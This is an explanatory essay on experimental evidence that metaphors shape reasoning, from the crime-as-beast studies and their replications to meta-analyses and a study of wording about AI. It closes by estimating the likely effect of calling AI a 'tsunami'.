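The image a speaker chooses can influence how listeners respond to a claim. The best-known evidence for this is about crime. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave 485 students a paragraph about rising crime in an invented city called Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half that it was a virus infecting it, with the same statistics in both versions. When asked what Addison should do, 74% of those who read about a beast proposed tougher enforcement, such as more police or jails, compared with 56% of those who read about a virus. Most of the rest wanted to address causes such as poverty and poor schools.

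In a second experiment, the two versions differed by only one word, and the gap was nearly as large, at 71% to 54%. In the first experiment, just 3% of readers identified the metaphor as influential, and most pointed to the statistics. When the researchers moved the metaphor to the end of the paragraph, it had no effect on what people wanted to investigate, which suggests that it works by changing how people interpret what comes after it. If the same is true of AI, "tsunami" would influence readers more in a headline than in the last line of an article.

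Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, later ran four experiments that included a neutral version calling crime a "problem," and found no effect of the metaphors. Reading about crime made people favor enforcement more, whatever the wording. The first three samples were too small to detect a small effect reliably, so the researchers used a larger sample in the fourth experiment, but still found no effect.

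The dispute was largely about how to classify one of the five policies readers could choose, neighborhood watch programs and community outreach. In 2011 people had rated it slightly closer to enforcement, so Steen and colleagues counted it as enforcement. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, asked new raters, who considered it closer to social reform. When they counted it as reform in Steen's largest experiment and a new one of their own, readers of the beast version were about five percentage points more likely to choose enforcement. Under the old count, the pooled results had shown those readers to be less likely to choose it.

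An effect is not very convincing if its direction depends on how one answer is classified. Thibodeau and Boroditsky therefore ran another experiment without the disputed option, in which 521 people chose between police patrols and better schooling. Of those who had read about a beast, 61.0% chose patrols, compared with 53.4% of those who had read about a virus. This is better evidence, but the difference is only just statistically significant and much smaller than the 18-point gap found in 2011. Political party made far more difference, with 70.7% of Republicans and 48.8% of Democrats choosing patrols.

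In *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, Christmann and Göhring (2016) tested 115 people and found the effect only after excluding the quarter of answers that mixed both kinds of policy. When they counted the mixed answers as the original study had, the difference was not significant.

Reviews of many experiments suggest that metaphors persuade, but weakly. *The Persuasive Effects of Metaphor* (Sopory and Dillard, 2002) found an average correlation of 0.07 between using a metaphor instead of literal language and a change in attitude. That is about equivalent to 53.5% of people agreeing after reading the metaphor and 46.5% after reading the literal version. Brugman and colleagues later combined 91 studies of political messages, with 34,783 participants, and also found that metaphors shifted beliefs and attitudes.

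The closest evidence on AI concerns a different kind of wording. Hou and colleagues mainly tested the effect of humanlike language. Some people read that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do," while others read that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them." The experiment used 13 measures, including fear of losing control and trust in safety testing. The results favored no real difference between the wordings on 12 measures and were unclear on the other. The experiment's packet of warnings about AI did make readers gloomier, so in a single sitting, what a text claimed about AI seemed to matter more than how it was phrased. Hou and colleagues caution that small effects of wording could still build up over years of exposure.

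Nobody seems to have tested whether the tsunami image changes people's views of AI. Judging by the other experiments, the word alone would probably change the views of only a few people in every hundred. But Brugman and colleagues found larger effects when a message was built around a metaphorical idea than when it only used metaphorical words. So if the tsunami comparison does change minds, it is more likely to do so by suggesting that nobody can stop what is coming, which is also the least accurate part of the comparison.
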